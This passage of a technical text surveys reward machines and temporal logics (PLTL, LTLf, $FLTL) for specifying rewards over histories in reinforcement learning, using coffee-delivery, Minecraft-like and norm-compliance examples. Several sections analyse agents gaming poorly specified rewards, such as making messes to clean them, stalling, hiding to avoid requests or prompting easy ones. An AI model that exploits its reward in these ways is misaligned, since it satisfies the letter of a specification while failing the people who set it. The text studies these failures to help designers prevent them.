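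A reward machine can also make a detector's error last. A single false *near_zombie* makes a simple penalty wrong for one step, but a single false *got_wood* moves the machine to the next stage, where it may stay for the rest of the run. Missing an event is likewise worse than missing a condition, because the condition will probably still be true on the next frame and can be detected then.

*RM-VLM* measured the effect by randomly flipping correct labels in a grid world with six coloured shapes. The agent had to visit all the red shapes first, then the blue ones, then the green ones. The paper compared an agent that treated every label as correct with one that tracked the probability of each machine state.

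| Chance of flipping each label | Runs in which the plain machine ended up in a wrong state | Success, labels at face value | Success, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Without flipped labels, both versions succeeded at least 98% of the time, so labels that were 95% accurate ruined the plain version's performance on a task it otherwise solved almost perfectly.

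Labelling errors do further damage when a program learns the reward machine from experience, because it may build the errors into the machine. To limit this, Parac and colleagues give more weight to runs with more certain labels. In their tests, agents that learned the machine this way did about as well as agents given a handmade one.

### Where current systems get their labels

Writing a detector for every proposition by hand is slow, and recent systems try to avoid it. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains a classifier on recorded runs in which every step is correctly labeled. The agent then uses the classifier to compute its own rewards for any reward machine built from the same propositions. The training data for the six-shape grid world was 5,000 runs of an agent moving at random. For a simulated robot task with two drawers and three boxes, the researchers steered the robot through 350 runs.

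Agents trained on these self-computed rewards scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1 on three grid tasks, measured by the true labels. The robot learned to pick up all three boxes in a fixed order, although no recording involved more than one box. A comparison model learned to predict the rewards directly from the same recordings, without separate propositions. In the robot tasks, a policy trained on that model's predictions earned a high return according to the model but almost nothing according to the true labels. Learning the vocabulary first and then combining it by logic therefore has an advantage over predicting rewards directly.

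The researchers call their datasets small, but 5,000 runs of 100 steps is half a million steps to label. In the experiments, a handwritten function labelled the steps, so the results don't show how well the method copes with tired or inconsistent human labellers. The paper also warns that ambiguous propositions could still lead to reward hacking, however precise the formal language built on them.

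Creus Castanver and colleagues use a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o) to write the labelling function as Python code. One model proposes the code along with the rest of the reward machine, another criticises it, and a person can approve or correct the result. In three difficult grid tasks with locked doors and keys, the agent came close to the maximum reward while the comparison methods learned nothing. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond.

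A designer can easily check in the code whether *got_wood* compares two states or looks at only one. But the code needs variables, which a simulator provides and a camera image doesn't. The experiments also added the machine's rewards to the environment's reward for finishing the task, so they show that the generated labels were good enough to guide learning, but not that they could define the goal alone.

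*RM-VLM* reads labels from images. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers a question about one proposition at a time, such as whether the drawer is open. Because some answers are wrong, the system keeps a probability $b(u)$ for each machine state $u$. When a label $\tilde L$ arrives, the new probability of state $v$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{u} b(u) \sum_{L \,:\, \delta(u,L)=v} P(L \mid u)\, P(\tilde L \mid L).$$

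The inner sum runs over every true label $L$ that would move the machine from $u$ to $v$. It weights each label by how likely it is in state $u$, $P(L \mid u)$, and by how often the detector outputs $\tilde L$ when $L$ is true.

In the paper's worked example, an agent on a grid of 64 squares has to reach a red object. Six squares hold objects, each with one colour and one shape. The detector reports 90% of true propositions and wrongly reports 5% of false ones. If it reports "red" but no shape, it has either reported a colour that isn't there or missed the shape, because every red object is also a circle or a triangle. A false colour is far more likely because most squares are empty, yet accepting the label "red" would end the task.

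| Detector's output | Probability that the agent is still searching | Probability that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| red, circle | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The reward is the change in the total the agent is expected to have earned so far. If arriving gives a reward of 1, the doubtful label gives about 0.06.

The researchers tested the method on the grid world, on a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, and on the room with boxes and balls. Each had four tasks, and the table gives the lowest and highest average score among them. (Scores are success rates, except that one grid task counts completed laps relative to an agent with perfect labels.)

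| Domain | Precision and recall of the labels | Score with these labels | Score with perfect labels | Best score without a reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 94.5%, 98.9% | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.00–0.34 |
| Robot arm | 78.9%, 85.3% | 0.53–0.98 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.02–0.73 |
| Room with boxes and balls | 99.0%, 97.0% | 0.56–0.93 | 0.58–0.93 | 0.18–0.44 |

Perfect labels would hardly have improved the results in the room, so the failures there must have other causes. The robot arm did worst at closing the drawer and window and locking both, scoring 0.53 with the model's labels and 0.97 with perfect ones. A different learning algorithm scored 0.92 on this task with the same imperfect rewards, but did worse than the first on both tasks involving the cube. The harm from label errors evidently also depends on the learning algorithm.

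The vision-language model correctly judged whether the window was fully open on only 59% of frames, whereas always answering "no" would have been right on 64%. The task of opening both the drawer and the window still succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 59% when the machine treated the labels as correct. The likely reason is that the machine has a separate stage for unlocking the window, which the model recognised at least 97% of the time. A false "window open" has little effect while the window is probably still locked.

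These results depend heavily on expert help. People wrote the propositions, the machines and the plausibility estimates used to train the policies. A separate test measured how reliably a language model could write them. The method also needs the detector's error rates, which the researchers estimated by comparing its output with correct labels on some of the runs. Underestimating the errors by half did no harm in the grid world. But when the true flip rate was 5% and the assumed rate was 10%, the agent's success rate fell from 0.52 to zero.

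## Stating behaviour that extends over time

A label describes a single step, but in E1 the visit to the factory comes after two errands, and a request for coffee may come long before the delivery. Bacchus and colleagues therefore attached rewards to behaviours (patterns in the history) instead of to single states. Later researchers kept that idea but changed the logic, disagreeing mostly about whether a formula should describe what the agent has done or what it should do.

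### Looking back from the present

Bacchus and colleagues argued that a reward should depend on what has actually happened. Their logic, PLTL, refers only to the present step and earlier ones, using mirror images of next, until, eventually and always:

- "Previously *p*" means that there was an earlier step and *p* was true on the one just before this.
- "*p* since *q*" means that *q* was true on some step up to now, and *p* has been true on every step after that one, including the present.
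- "Once *p*" means that *p* is true now or was true on some earlier step.
- "Always so far *p*" means that *p* has been true on every step up to now.

In the usual forward-looking logics, whether a formula is true now can depend on steps the agent hasn't taken yet, in which case nobody can tell yet whether to reward the agent.

After every step, a pair $(r : \varphi)$ gives the agent a reward of $r$ if the history so far satisfies $\varphi$. The agent can therefore receive the same reward many times.

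This makes "reach the goal" ambiguous. Bacchus and colleagues list several versions, which give reward on different steps of the same run. Suppose a goal *G* is true on steps 3, 4 and 7 of an eight-step run.

| Formula | Steps that earn the reward |
|---|---|
| *G* | 3, 4, 7 |
| once *G* | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| *G*, and not previously once *G* | 3 |
| *G*, and *G* was false on the two steps before | 3, 7 |

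"Once *G*" can never become false again. If it pays 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9 and the run has no end, its value at the moment of completion is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10.$$

The version that gives the reward only the first time is worth 1. If there are no other rewards or penalties, the agent behaves the same way under both versions, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy. But if the agent has to accept a penalty of 3 just before it reaches the goal, it would do so for a reward worth 10 and not for one worth 1.

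Under the formula in the bottom row of the table, an agent that keeps *G* true all the time earns the reward only once, because on every later step *G* was also true on the step before. To earn the reward again, the agent must let *G* be false for two steps. If *G* means that the office is clean, this formula again gives the robot a reason to make messes so that it can clean them up.

PLTL is especially well suited to rewarding responses to requests. The formula "*coffee*, and previously (not *coffee* since *request*)" rewards only the first coffee after each request. A designer can also set deadlines and, because rewards add up, combine several to reward speed. Suppose one pair gives a reward of 1 for coffee on the step right after a request, another gives 1 for coffee within two steps, and a third gives 1 for coffee within three. The robot then receives 3 for delivering coffee after one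 step, 2 after two and 1 after three. Bacchus and colleagues claimed only that their logic can express a large and useful class of rewards, not every interesting one.

### Promising a reward

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, turned the logic round. They used a forward-looking language with one extra symbol, a dollar sign, which means that the agent receives the reward now. With the word *pay* in place of the symbol, two of their formulas are:

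- "Always (if *p*, then *pay*)", which rewards every step on which *p* is true.
- "Not *p* until (*p* and *pay*)", which rewards only the first such step.

(Their "until" is weak, so the formula doesn't require *p* ever to come true.)

The formula "always (if *p*, then *reward*)" would be true even if the agent were rewarded on every step. A program therefore gives a reward only when the formula would be false without it. After each step, the program assumes that there is no reward and checks whether the formula can still be true. For example, "not *p* until (*p* and *reward*)" carries over unchanged to the next step while *p* is false. When *p* becomes true, withholding the reward would make the formula false, so the agent gets the reward. This satisfies the formula, and the program stops checking it.

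Thiébaux and colleagues objected to PLTL mainly on computational grounds. They wanted to use search methods that construct states only as they reach them, but a simple translation of PLTL produced far more states than necessary, and a thorough one had to work through all the states in advance. They also thought that some rewards are better described in terms of the past and others in terms of the future. For example, parents might give children dessert because they have been good all day, or promise them a movie if they tidy their room.

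The drawback is that a designer can write formulas that make no sense as rewards. "If *p* is true next, give a reward now" makes the reward depend on the future. "Either reward every *p* or reward every not-*p*" doesn't determine which of the two to reward. Thiébaux and colleagues tell designers to avoid such formulas, and their program reports an error when a formula becomes impossible to satisfy. PLTL's grammar rules out dependence on the future.

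A forward-looking formula can also give a reward once, or on every step from some point onwards. In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives 5.2 the first time *p* is true, and 7.3 on every step from the first *q* onwards. On a step where both rewards apply, it receives 12.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an endless run, the total discounted reward is 73 for achieving *q* and 5.2 for achieving *p*.

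### Treating the history as complete

*LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) removes the special symbol and evaluates an ordinary forward-looking formula on the history as if the run ended at the current step. "Eventually *G*" then means that *G* has happened by now, and "always not *near_zombie*" means that no zombie has been nearby so far. The logics are LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL but applies to finite sequences, and LDLf, which adds patterns similar to those in a text search.

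The paper that proposes LDLf for rewards objects to PLTL because PLTL can't express every behaviour that a finite automaton can recognise, whereas LDLf can. It also argues that $FLTL has a more complicated meaning, is little used elsewhere and contains many formulas that don't describe reasonable rewards. In its main example, a physician should repeatedly examine a patient and then update the record, uploading the records now and then and always at the end. This takes one short expression in LDLf and five clauses in LTLf. The proposed language was also expected to be more intuitive, but the paper reports no test with users.

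Familiar formulas can produce odd results when the agent is rewarded on every unfinished history. One of the paper's examples is "always (if *request*, then eventually *coffee*)", which means that the robot serves every request. Suppose somebody asks for coffee on step 2 of a six-step run and the robot brings it on step 5.

| Formula | Steps that earn the reward |
|---|---|
| always (if *request*, then eventually *coffee*) | 1, 5, 6 |
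| *coffee*, and previously (not *coffee* since *request*) | 5 |

The LTLf and PLTL formulas are both reasonable formal versions of "serve coffee when asked", but they reward the robot differently. The LTLf formula is true whenever no request is outstanding, so the robot receives a reward on step 1 for doing nothing, and it would receive the most reward if nobody ever asked for coffee. Under the PLTL formula, the robot receives rewards for deliveries, so it gains from more requests.

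Brafman and colleagues also describe a different rule, which rewards the agent only for complete runs. The agent ends the run with a *stop* action and receives the reward attached to each formula that is true of the whole run. No formula can be rewarded twice, but the agent gets nothing for a formula that was true earlier and has since become false. It therefore has to make as many formulas as possible true at the same time.

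### Fetching coffee, step by step

Camacho and colleagues work through a task that combines an order of events, a prohibition and a single payment. An agent in a grid of offices must fetch coffee and take it to the office without ever stepping on a decoration. The propositions *coffee*, *office* and *decoration* are true when the agent is on a square of that kind, and coffee and office are on different squares. The reward is 1 for satisfying this LTLf formula:

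$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{always}\,(\neg\,\textit{decoration})\\
\wedge\;\;&\text{eventually}\,(\textit{coffee} \wedge \text{eventually}\ \textit{office})\\
\wedge\;\;&\text{always}\,(\textit{coffee} \rightarrow \text{next always}\,(\textit{office} \leftrightarrow \textit{final}))
\end{aligned}
$$

- The "always not *decoration*" line means that the agent has kept off the decorations so far.
- The "eventually" line means that it has reached the coffee and then, at the same step or later, the office. An agent that visits the office only before fetching the coffee doesn't satisfy it.
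- The line with *final* is the pay-once clause. *final* is true only at the last step of the history, the one that has no next step. After fetching the coffee, the agent must be in the office at the last step and at no step before it.

When the agent arrives with the coffee, its arrival is the last step of the history, so the reward-once clause is true. One step later, the arrival is no longer the last step, so the clause is false. It stays false for the rest of the run, whatever the agent does, because the arrival remains in the history.

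The researchers also give a PLTL version. A slightly shorter formula with the same meaning is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{always so far}\,(\neg\,\textit{decoration}) \;\wedge\; \textit{office} \;\wedge\; \text{once}\ \textit{coffee}\\
\wedge\;\;&\neg\,\text{previously once}\,(\textit{office} \wedge \text{once}\ \textit{coffee}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula is true when the agent is in the office now, has been to the coffee, and has avoided the decorations. The formula's last line requires that the agent has not made this delivery before. PLTL needs no symbol for the end of the history, because a formula is always evaluated at the present step.

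To turn a formula into a reward machine, Camacho and colleagues first translate it into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the histories satisfying the formula. They then attach the reward to every transition that leads into an accepting state. One way to find the automaton's states is to ask, after each label, what the agent still has to do, and to create a state for each different answer. At the start, the agent must get coffee and then reach the office while avoiding decorations. Once it has the coffee, it only has to reach the office while avoiding decorations. After it steps on a decoration, nothing it does can make the formula true.

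| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee yet | *decoration* | failed | 0 |
| no coffee yet | *coffee*, no *decoration* | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee yet | neither | no coffee yet | 0 |
| has coffee | *decoration* | failed | 0 |
| has coffee | *office*, no *decoration* | delivered | 1 |
| has coffee | neither | has coffee | 0 |
| delivered | anything | delivered | 0 |
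| failed | anything | failed | 0 |

Here is what the machine does on a run that succeeds and on one that fails.

| Step | Successful run: label | State after the step | Reward | Failed run: label | State after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no coffee yet | 0 | *coffee* | has coffee | 0 |
| 2 | *coffee* | has coffee | 0 | *decoration* | failed | 0 |
| 3 | none | has coffee | 0 | none | failed | 0 |
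| 4 | *office* | delivered | 1 | *office* | failed | 0 |
| 5 | *office* | delivered | 0 | *office* | failed | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the successful run has a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and the failed run has a return of 0. Without the clause that gives the reward only once, the agent would keep receiving a reward of 1 on every step after the delivery as long as it stayed off the decorations, and its return in an endless run would be about 7.3.

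The table follows the machine that Camacho and colleagues draw, which differs slightly from a literal translation of the formula. The formula becomes false one step after the delivery, so a literally translated automaton would then move from "delivered" to "failed". The rewards are the same either way because neither state gives any. Merging the two states would leave only three, but somebody checking the machine could no longer tell success from failure.

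The clause that gives the reward only once also limits the prohibition to the time before the delivery. An agent that steps on a decoration before delivering the coffee to the office loses its chance of a reward, but after the delivery it can step on decorations without penalty. A designer who wants to protect them for the rest of the run needs a separate pair for that.

Another way to give a reward only once is to end the run, so that there are no later steps to reward. In *RM-VLM*, the run ends as soon as the machine reaches its accepting or rejecting state. This works for a single errand, but if an agent has to follow all of E1 to E4, finishing the bridge would also end the gem deliveries.

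Until the delivery, the machine gives the same reward to an agent one square from the office as to one that never moves. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) addresses this with a version of LTLf in which a formula can be satisfied to a degree. The paper's procedure automatically builds a monitor from such a formula, and the monitor rewards the agent for progress during the run.

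### The formula for the bridge

For E1, the instruction to make a bridge from wood and iron, Camacho and colleagues give the following formula:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{eventually}\,(\textit{got\_wood} \wedge \text{eventually}\ \textit{used\_factory})\\
\wedge\;\;&\text{eventually}\,(\textit{got\_iron} \wedge \text{eventually}\ \textit{used\_factory})
\end{aligned}
$$

Together, the two halves require the agent to use the factory after collecting both materials, even though each half mentions its own use of the factory. Suppose the agent gets wood on step 2 and iron on step 5. The iron half requires a use of the factory on step 5 or later, by which time the agent has collected the wood too. If the iron comes first, the wood half requires a use of the factory after both.

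The machine for this formula shows the same thing. (The table assumes at most one event per step.)

| Still to do | After *got_wood* | After *got_iron* | After *used_factory* |
|---|---|---|---|
| wood and iron, then factory | iron, then factory | wood, then factory | no change |
| iron, then factory | no change | factory | no change |
| wood, then factory | factory | no change | no change |
| factory | no change | no change | finished |
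| finished | no change | no change | no change |

Using the factory too early does not change the machine's state, even if the agent uses up its wood there. The machine can therefore still reach "finished" without a bridge being built, because *got_wood* records only that the agent once got wood.

A stricter version requires the agent to have both materials just before it uses the factory:

$$\text{eventually}\,(\textit{has\_wood} \wedge \textit{has\_iron} \wedge \text{next}\ \textit{used\_factory}).$$

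The formula uses "next" because *has_wood* describes the agent's bag after each step. If making the bridge uses up the wood, *has_wood* is already false on the step when the agent uses the factory. The formula would still need *made_bridge* to guarantee a bridge.

Both formulas also lack a clause that limits the reward to one time. Once either becomes true, it stays true, so under the reward rule a bridge with a reward of 1 is worth 10 in an endless run. Camacho and colleagues offered the E1 formula to illustrate LTL, not as a finished specification. In their experiments, the agent received 1 on completing a task and 0 on every other step.

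### Choosing a direction

E1 is easier to check when the formula looks back:

$$\textit{used\_factory} \wedge \text{once}\ \textit{got\_wood} \wedge \text{once}\ \textit{got\_iron}.$$

The formula holds when the agent is using the factory now and has already collected both materials, so the factory clearly comes last. It rewards every use of the factory after the agent has collected both materials. Adding "and not previously once" followed by the same three conditions limits the reward to the first such use.

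*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) gives similar examples. To require a new ticket before every bus ride, a designer can write "always so far (if *take_bus*, then previously (not *take_bus* since *buy_ticket*))". The forward-looking version is longer and harder to follow. But anything a designer can write in LTLf can also be written as a formula that looks back, and vice versa.

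Backward-looking formulas and LTLf formulas differ in how large their automata can become. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the automaton for a backward-looking formula is at most exponentially larger than the formula, while for LTLf the growth can be doubly exponential. (Camacho and colleagues had listed the doubly exponential bound for both.) For a formula of length 5, leaving out constants, the worst cases are $2^5 = 32$ and $2^{2^5}$, which is about 4.3 billion. Brafman and colleagues note that the automata are usually manageable in size.

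Looking back is cheaper because a program can update each part of the formula from its value one step earlier:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{once}\ p \text{ now} \;&=\; p \text{ now, or once } p \text{ on the step before}\\
p \text{ since } q \text{ now} \;&=\; q \text{ now, or } (p \text{ now, and } p \text{ since } q \text{ on the step before})
\end{aligned}
$$

For the coffee task, the program needs to store three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has stepped on a decoration, whether it has been to the coffee, and whether it has made a delivery. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) points out that a program can produce an automaton in this compressed form in time proportional to the length of the formula, but listing every combination as a separate state can take exponential space.

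Some rewards require a large memory in any notation. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for *P* having been true exactly *n* steps ago. The agent must remember whether *P* was true on each of the last *n* steps, because each one will determine a future reward. For ten steps, it must distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories.

A designer can't get the smaller automaton by writing in LTLf and then translating to the past version. De Giacomo and colleagues warn that translating between the two takes so much computation that the past version makes sense only if the designer can state the behaviour briefly in it directly. Designers can usually do this for requests, permissions and "only after" conditions. LTLf may be more natural for a promise or a plan, although the evidence for that is logicians' intuition.

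### From history back to a single step

Both directions lead to a machine whose current state, $u$, summarises the relevant history. When the agent takes action $a$ in environment state $s$ and reaches $s'$, the machine's next state and the reward are

$$u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')), \qquad r = \rho(u, L(s,a,s')).$$

The function $\delta$ gives the next machine state and $\rho$ gives the reward, exactly as in the table for the coffee task. Neither formula mentions anything before the latest step except $u$. If the agent's state is the pair $(s,u)$, the reward therefore depends only on the latest step and is Markovian. The pair also changes in the way standard algorithms expect:

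$$P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) adds that $u$ still depends on the history. Bacchus and colleagues proved that, in their own construction, the best policy over the enlarged states is also the best policy for the original task, so such a summary is enough.

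As with the freezer, the policy needs this memory too, because from the same square the agent should head for the coffee in the state "no coffee yet" and for the office in "has coffee". On a grid of 100 squares, a machine with four states gives at most 400 pairs of square and state, whereas the number of possible histories grows with every step.

In *DeepDFA* (2026), the automaton's state serves the same purpose for an agent that sees images of a Minecraft-like world, where the current image doesn't show which items the agent visited earlier. Because the policy takes $u$ as an input, the agent still needs the machine and the labelling function after training, even if it no longer receives rewards.

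## Stating prohibitions and conditions

An agent delivers coffee on a particular step, and a program can reward it then. No step completes "always avoid zombies" (E3). Camacho and colleagues write the instruction as

$$\text{always}\,(\neg\,\textit{near\_zombie}),$$

which is an example of a safe formula: a bad beginning to a run can make it false for good, but no beginning can make it true for good. One step near a zombie breaks E3, while an agent with a thousand clean steps behind it can still break it on the next. E1 is the reverse, a co-safe formula, which stays true once it has become true.

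### When to pay for a ban

A ban has no moment of success, so the designer has to choose when to give the reward. A reward given at the end of the run may be delayed so much that it hardly counts. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 on step 100 is worth about 0.00003 at the start.

Attaching a reward $r$ to the formula for E3 pays the agent on every step until its first violation. If that violation comes on step $n$ of an endless run, the agent earns

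$$r\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-2}) = 10r - 0.9^{\,n-1}\cdot 10r.$$

The $10r$ is the same for every policy, so this scheme amounts to a penalty of $10r$ for the first violation and none for later ones.

Rewarding clean steps and penalizing steps near a zombie create different incentives if the agent can end the run. Suppose the agent earns 0.15 for every clean step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the run ends when the agent finishes a bridge worth 1. Finishing on the first step would earn 1.15, but standing in a safe corner forever would earn 1.5. A penalty for each step near a zombie gives the agent no reason to stall, and it still deters an agent that has already gone near one.

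### A penalty or a clause

The designer can state the ban separately from the goal, using one pair that rewards the bridge and another that subtracts $p$ for a step near a zombie. Or the designer can add the ban as a clause to the bridge formula, as with the decorations in the coffee task, so that a violation forfeits the reward.

Suppose the bridge gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A safe path takes 10 steps, while a shortcut takes 6 but passes a zombie on step 3.

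| Path | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.3 | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Shortcut | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0 |

The shortcut pays better whenever

$$0.9^5 - 0.9^2 p > 0.9^9, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 0.9^3 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.25.$$

Other situations need quite different penalties.

| Situation | Penalty needed to deter the shortcut |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.25 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.04 |
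| Safe path of 30 steps | 0.67 |
| No safe path | 0.73 |
| Bridge worth 10 | 2.5 |
| Zombie present on only one trip in ten | 2.5 |

The clause needs no such tuning when the violation is certain. But it is less effective when the violation is only a risk, because the agent can never lose more than the bridge is worth. If the zombie is there on one trip in ten, the shortcut earns 0.53 on average and the agent takes it. It would take the shortcut until the chance of meeting the zombie reached about 34%.

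The clause also stops guiding the agent after an accidental violation. An agent that has brushed past a zombie on step 1 can no longer earn the reward, so it has no reason to avoid other zombies or to build the bridge. A designer can use the clause to define success and add a penalty to cover everything else. If no gain should ever justify a violation, the ban has to be enforced outside the reward, for example by a shield, a program that blocks actions likely to lead to a violation.

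### Three readings of "stay in the shed"

E2 says "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight". Camacho and colleagues formalise it as

$$\text{always}\,(\textit{is\_night} \rightarrow \textit{at\_shed}).$$

With the propositions as defined earlier, the agent must be inside on the first dark step. But "stay" could also mean only that an agent already in the shed may not leave in the dark:

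$$\text{always so far}\,\big((\textit{is\_night} \wedge \text{previously}\ \textit{at\_shed}) \rightarrow \textit{at\_shed}\big).$$

A reading between these gives the agent time to get home. It keeps the ban on leaving and adds that the agent must be inside by the third dark step:

$$\text{always so far}\,\big((\textit{is\_night} \wedge \text{previously}\,(\textit{is\_night} \wedge \text{previously}\ \textit{is\_night})) \rightarrow \textit{at\_shed}\big).$$

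Here is how five runs fare when steps 2 to 5 are dark.

| Agent's position on steps 1–6 | Night implies shed | Do not leave | Deadline, and do not leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| in, in, in, in, in, out | kept | kept | kept |
| out, out, in, in, in, out | broken | kept | kept |
| out, out, out, out, in, out | broken | kept | broken |
| out, out, out, out, out, out | broken | kept | broken |
| in, in, out, in, in, out | broken | broken | broken |

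The "do not leave" reading allows an agent to spend the whole night among the zombies. It even slightly encourages this, because an agent acquires a duty only by going inside. Under the strict reading, if night falls without warning, an agent can be sure of complying only by never leaving the shed, which means it never builds a bridge.

The English sentence doesn't specify whether the agent has to enter, or how soon. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) distinguishes achievement obligations, which require something to happen at least once before a deadline, from maintenance obligations, which require something to remain true until a deadline. The version of E2 with a deadline contains both, because the agent must get inside in time and then stay until daylight. The specification must also state whether the agent has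 to be inside on the step when daylight arrives. The paper's formula for maintenance includes that step, so an agent that steps out at first light, as in the top row, would break it.

### Conditions that are true because nothing happened

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. This is harmless in a proof, but an agent may be able to influence the "if" part. The coffee robot from the discussion of LTLf could collect its reward without serving anyone if nobody asked for coffee.

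Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, rewards are not discounted, and each delivery comes three steps after the request. The table compares a robot that hides from people with robots that do other things.

| Reward | Hides | Answers 5 requests | Prompts and answers 20 | Ignores 5, from step 10 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step with no request open | 100 | 85 | 40 | 9 |
| +1 for each answered request | 0 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
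| −1 for each request unanswered after 5 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The reward in the top row makes hiding the best policy, and the one in the middle row makes prompting requests the best. Penalising missed requests removes both incentives, but it only leaves the policies tied, so even a small penalty for walking to the coffee machine makes hiding the best policy again.

Neufeld and colleagues ran into this problem when training agents with restraining bolts, which are sets of formulas with rewards that a designer adds to an agent that already has a task. When they rewarded agents for complying with conditional rules, the agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

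Their worked example shows that the size of the reward may not help. A merchant earns 50 points for each piece of ore or wood it extracts and 100 for each one it sells at the market. A rule forbids cutting down trees, and the merchant receives $r$ on each step on which it complies. Bandits are attacking it. It can fight its way out and carry on to the market, or keep making hopeless attempts to escape, complying with the rule about trees all the while. With a discount factor of 0.9:

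- The merchant leaves the tree alone only if $r > 50 + 100 \cdot 0.9^6 \approx 103$.
- It prefers the trip to 15 failed escapes, after which it loses 50 points, only if $r < 60$.

No reward satisfies both conditions. The calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward by cutting down the tree. If the formula stayed false for the rest of the run, as an "always" formula normally does once violated, an $r$ of about 22.0 would be enough to save the tree. But the merchant would gain by wasting a few steps before finishing the trip once $r$ exceeded about 21.6, so there would still be no value that works, though the margin is narrow.

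The paper's remedy is to penalise violations instead. The designer negates the rule, so that "always (if *at_tree*, then not *extract*)" becomes "eventually (*at_tree* and *extract*)", and attaches a negative reward to the result. The automaton resets after each violation, so later violations are penalised too. In the merchant's case, any penalty above 103 works, however large.

This stops the agent from stalling but not from hiding, because an agent facing a penalty still gains by avoiding the situations in which the rule applies. That avoidance is welcome when the rule bans cutting trees, but not when it covers coffee requests. For those, the designer might try penalizing the robot 1 for each request and refunding the penalty on delivery, but no fixed refund is neutral for every delivery. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delivery after three steps, a refund of 1 leaves the robot 0.27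 worse off than if nobody had asked. A refund of 1.37 makes that delivery neutral, but a two-step delivery then yields a net gain of 0.11, which gives the robot a reason to prompt easy requests.

Where possible, a condition the agent can't influence is safer. For example, a schedule can generate the requests during training, though the policy then gets no practice with people whose requests depend on its behaviour. Designers should also count how often the condition was true in recorded runs, because a perfect record with no requests is not evidence of how the robot serves coffee.

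### Requests still open at the end

"Whenever asked, eventually deliver" is neither safe nor co-safe. In an endless run, no finite history can show that the robot has violated or satisfied the instruction, because the robot can always deliver later and somebody can always ask again. Adding a deadline turns the instruction into a ban on leaving any request open for more than, say, five steps. A program can detect a violation of that ban when it happens.

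A request may arrive two steps before a training run ends, too late for the robot to fulfill it. If the designer counts this as a failure, the robot loses reward for something it could not have done, but if the designer forgives it, a robot that can end the run can avoid any inconvenient request. Under the deadline formula of Neufeld and colleagues, a violation occurs only when the deadline arrives with the duty unmet, so a run that ends earlier brings no penalty. The designer could instead accept no new requests near the end and let the run continue until every open one is answered or overdue. This takes extra steps, and the robot may learn that no new requests arrive late in a run.

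Under Brafman and colleagues' rule, which rewards only complete runs, the robot chooses when to stop. It can finish a delivery first, but it can also stop before anyone asks for one. The end of the run also matters in E2. If the run ends at night, "*at_shed* until *daylight*" is false even for an agent that never left the shed, because the ordinary "until" requires daylight to come.

### Rules for when a rule has been broken

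The rule "If a zombie does get close, lead it away from the shed" applies only to an agent that has already broken E3. Logicians call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. Other rules make exceptions, such as "do not cut down trees, but you may take wood if you have none". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) calls this exception a strong permission, meaning that it explicitly overrides a ban and isn't just the absence of one. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, was developed for rules like these, and researchers have disagreed about whether temporal logic can express them too.

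Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that it might not be suitable. His example is an invented privacy act with three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

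Suppose a firm without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the offence of collecting it, but the firm was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information remains illegal. Governatori translated "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". The ban on medical information became "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information". Because the firm did collect personal information, this formula is true of it even though it broke the ban. The formulas for the other rules are also true of the firm.

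Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault, since being allowed to do something is different from being about to do it. They left out any symbol for permission and used ordinary LTL to sort runs into fully compliant, weakly compliant (every illegal collection of personal information is later made good) and violating. A run is violating if it satisfies

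$$\text{eventually}\,\big(\neg\,\textit{order} \wedge (\textit{medical} \vee (\textit{personal} \wedge \neg\,\text{eventually}\ \textit{destroyed}))\big).$$

The firm's run satisfies this formula, as it should.

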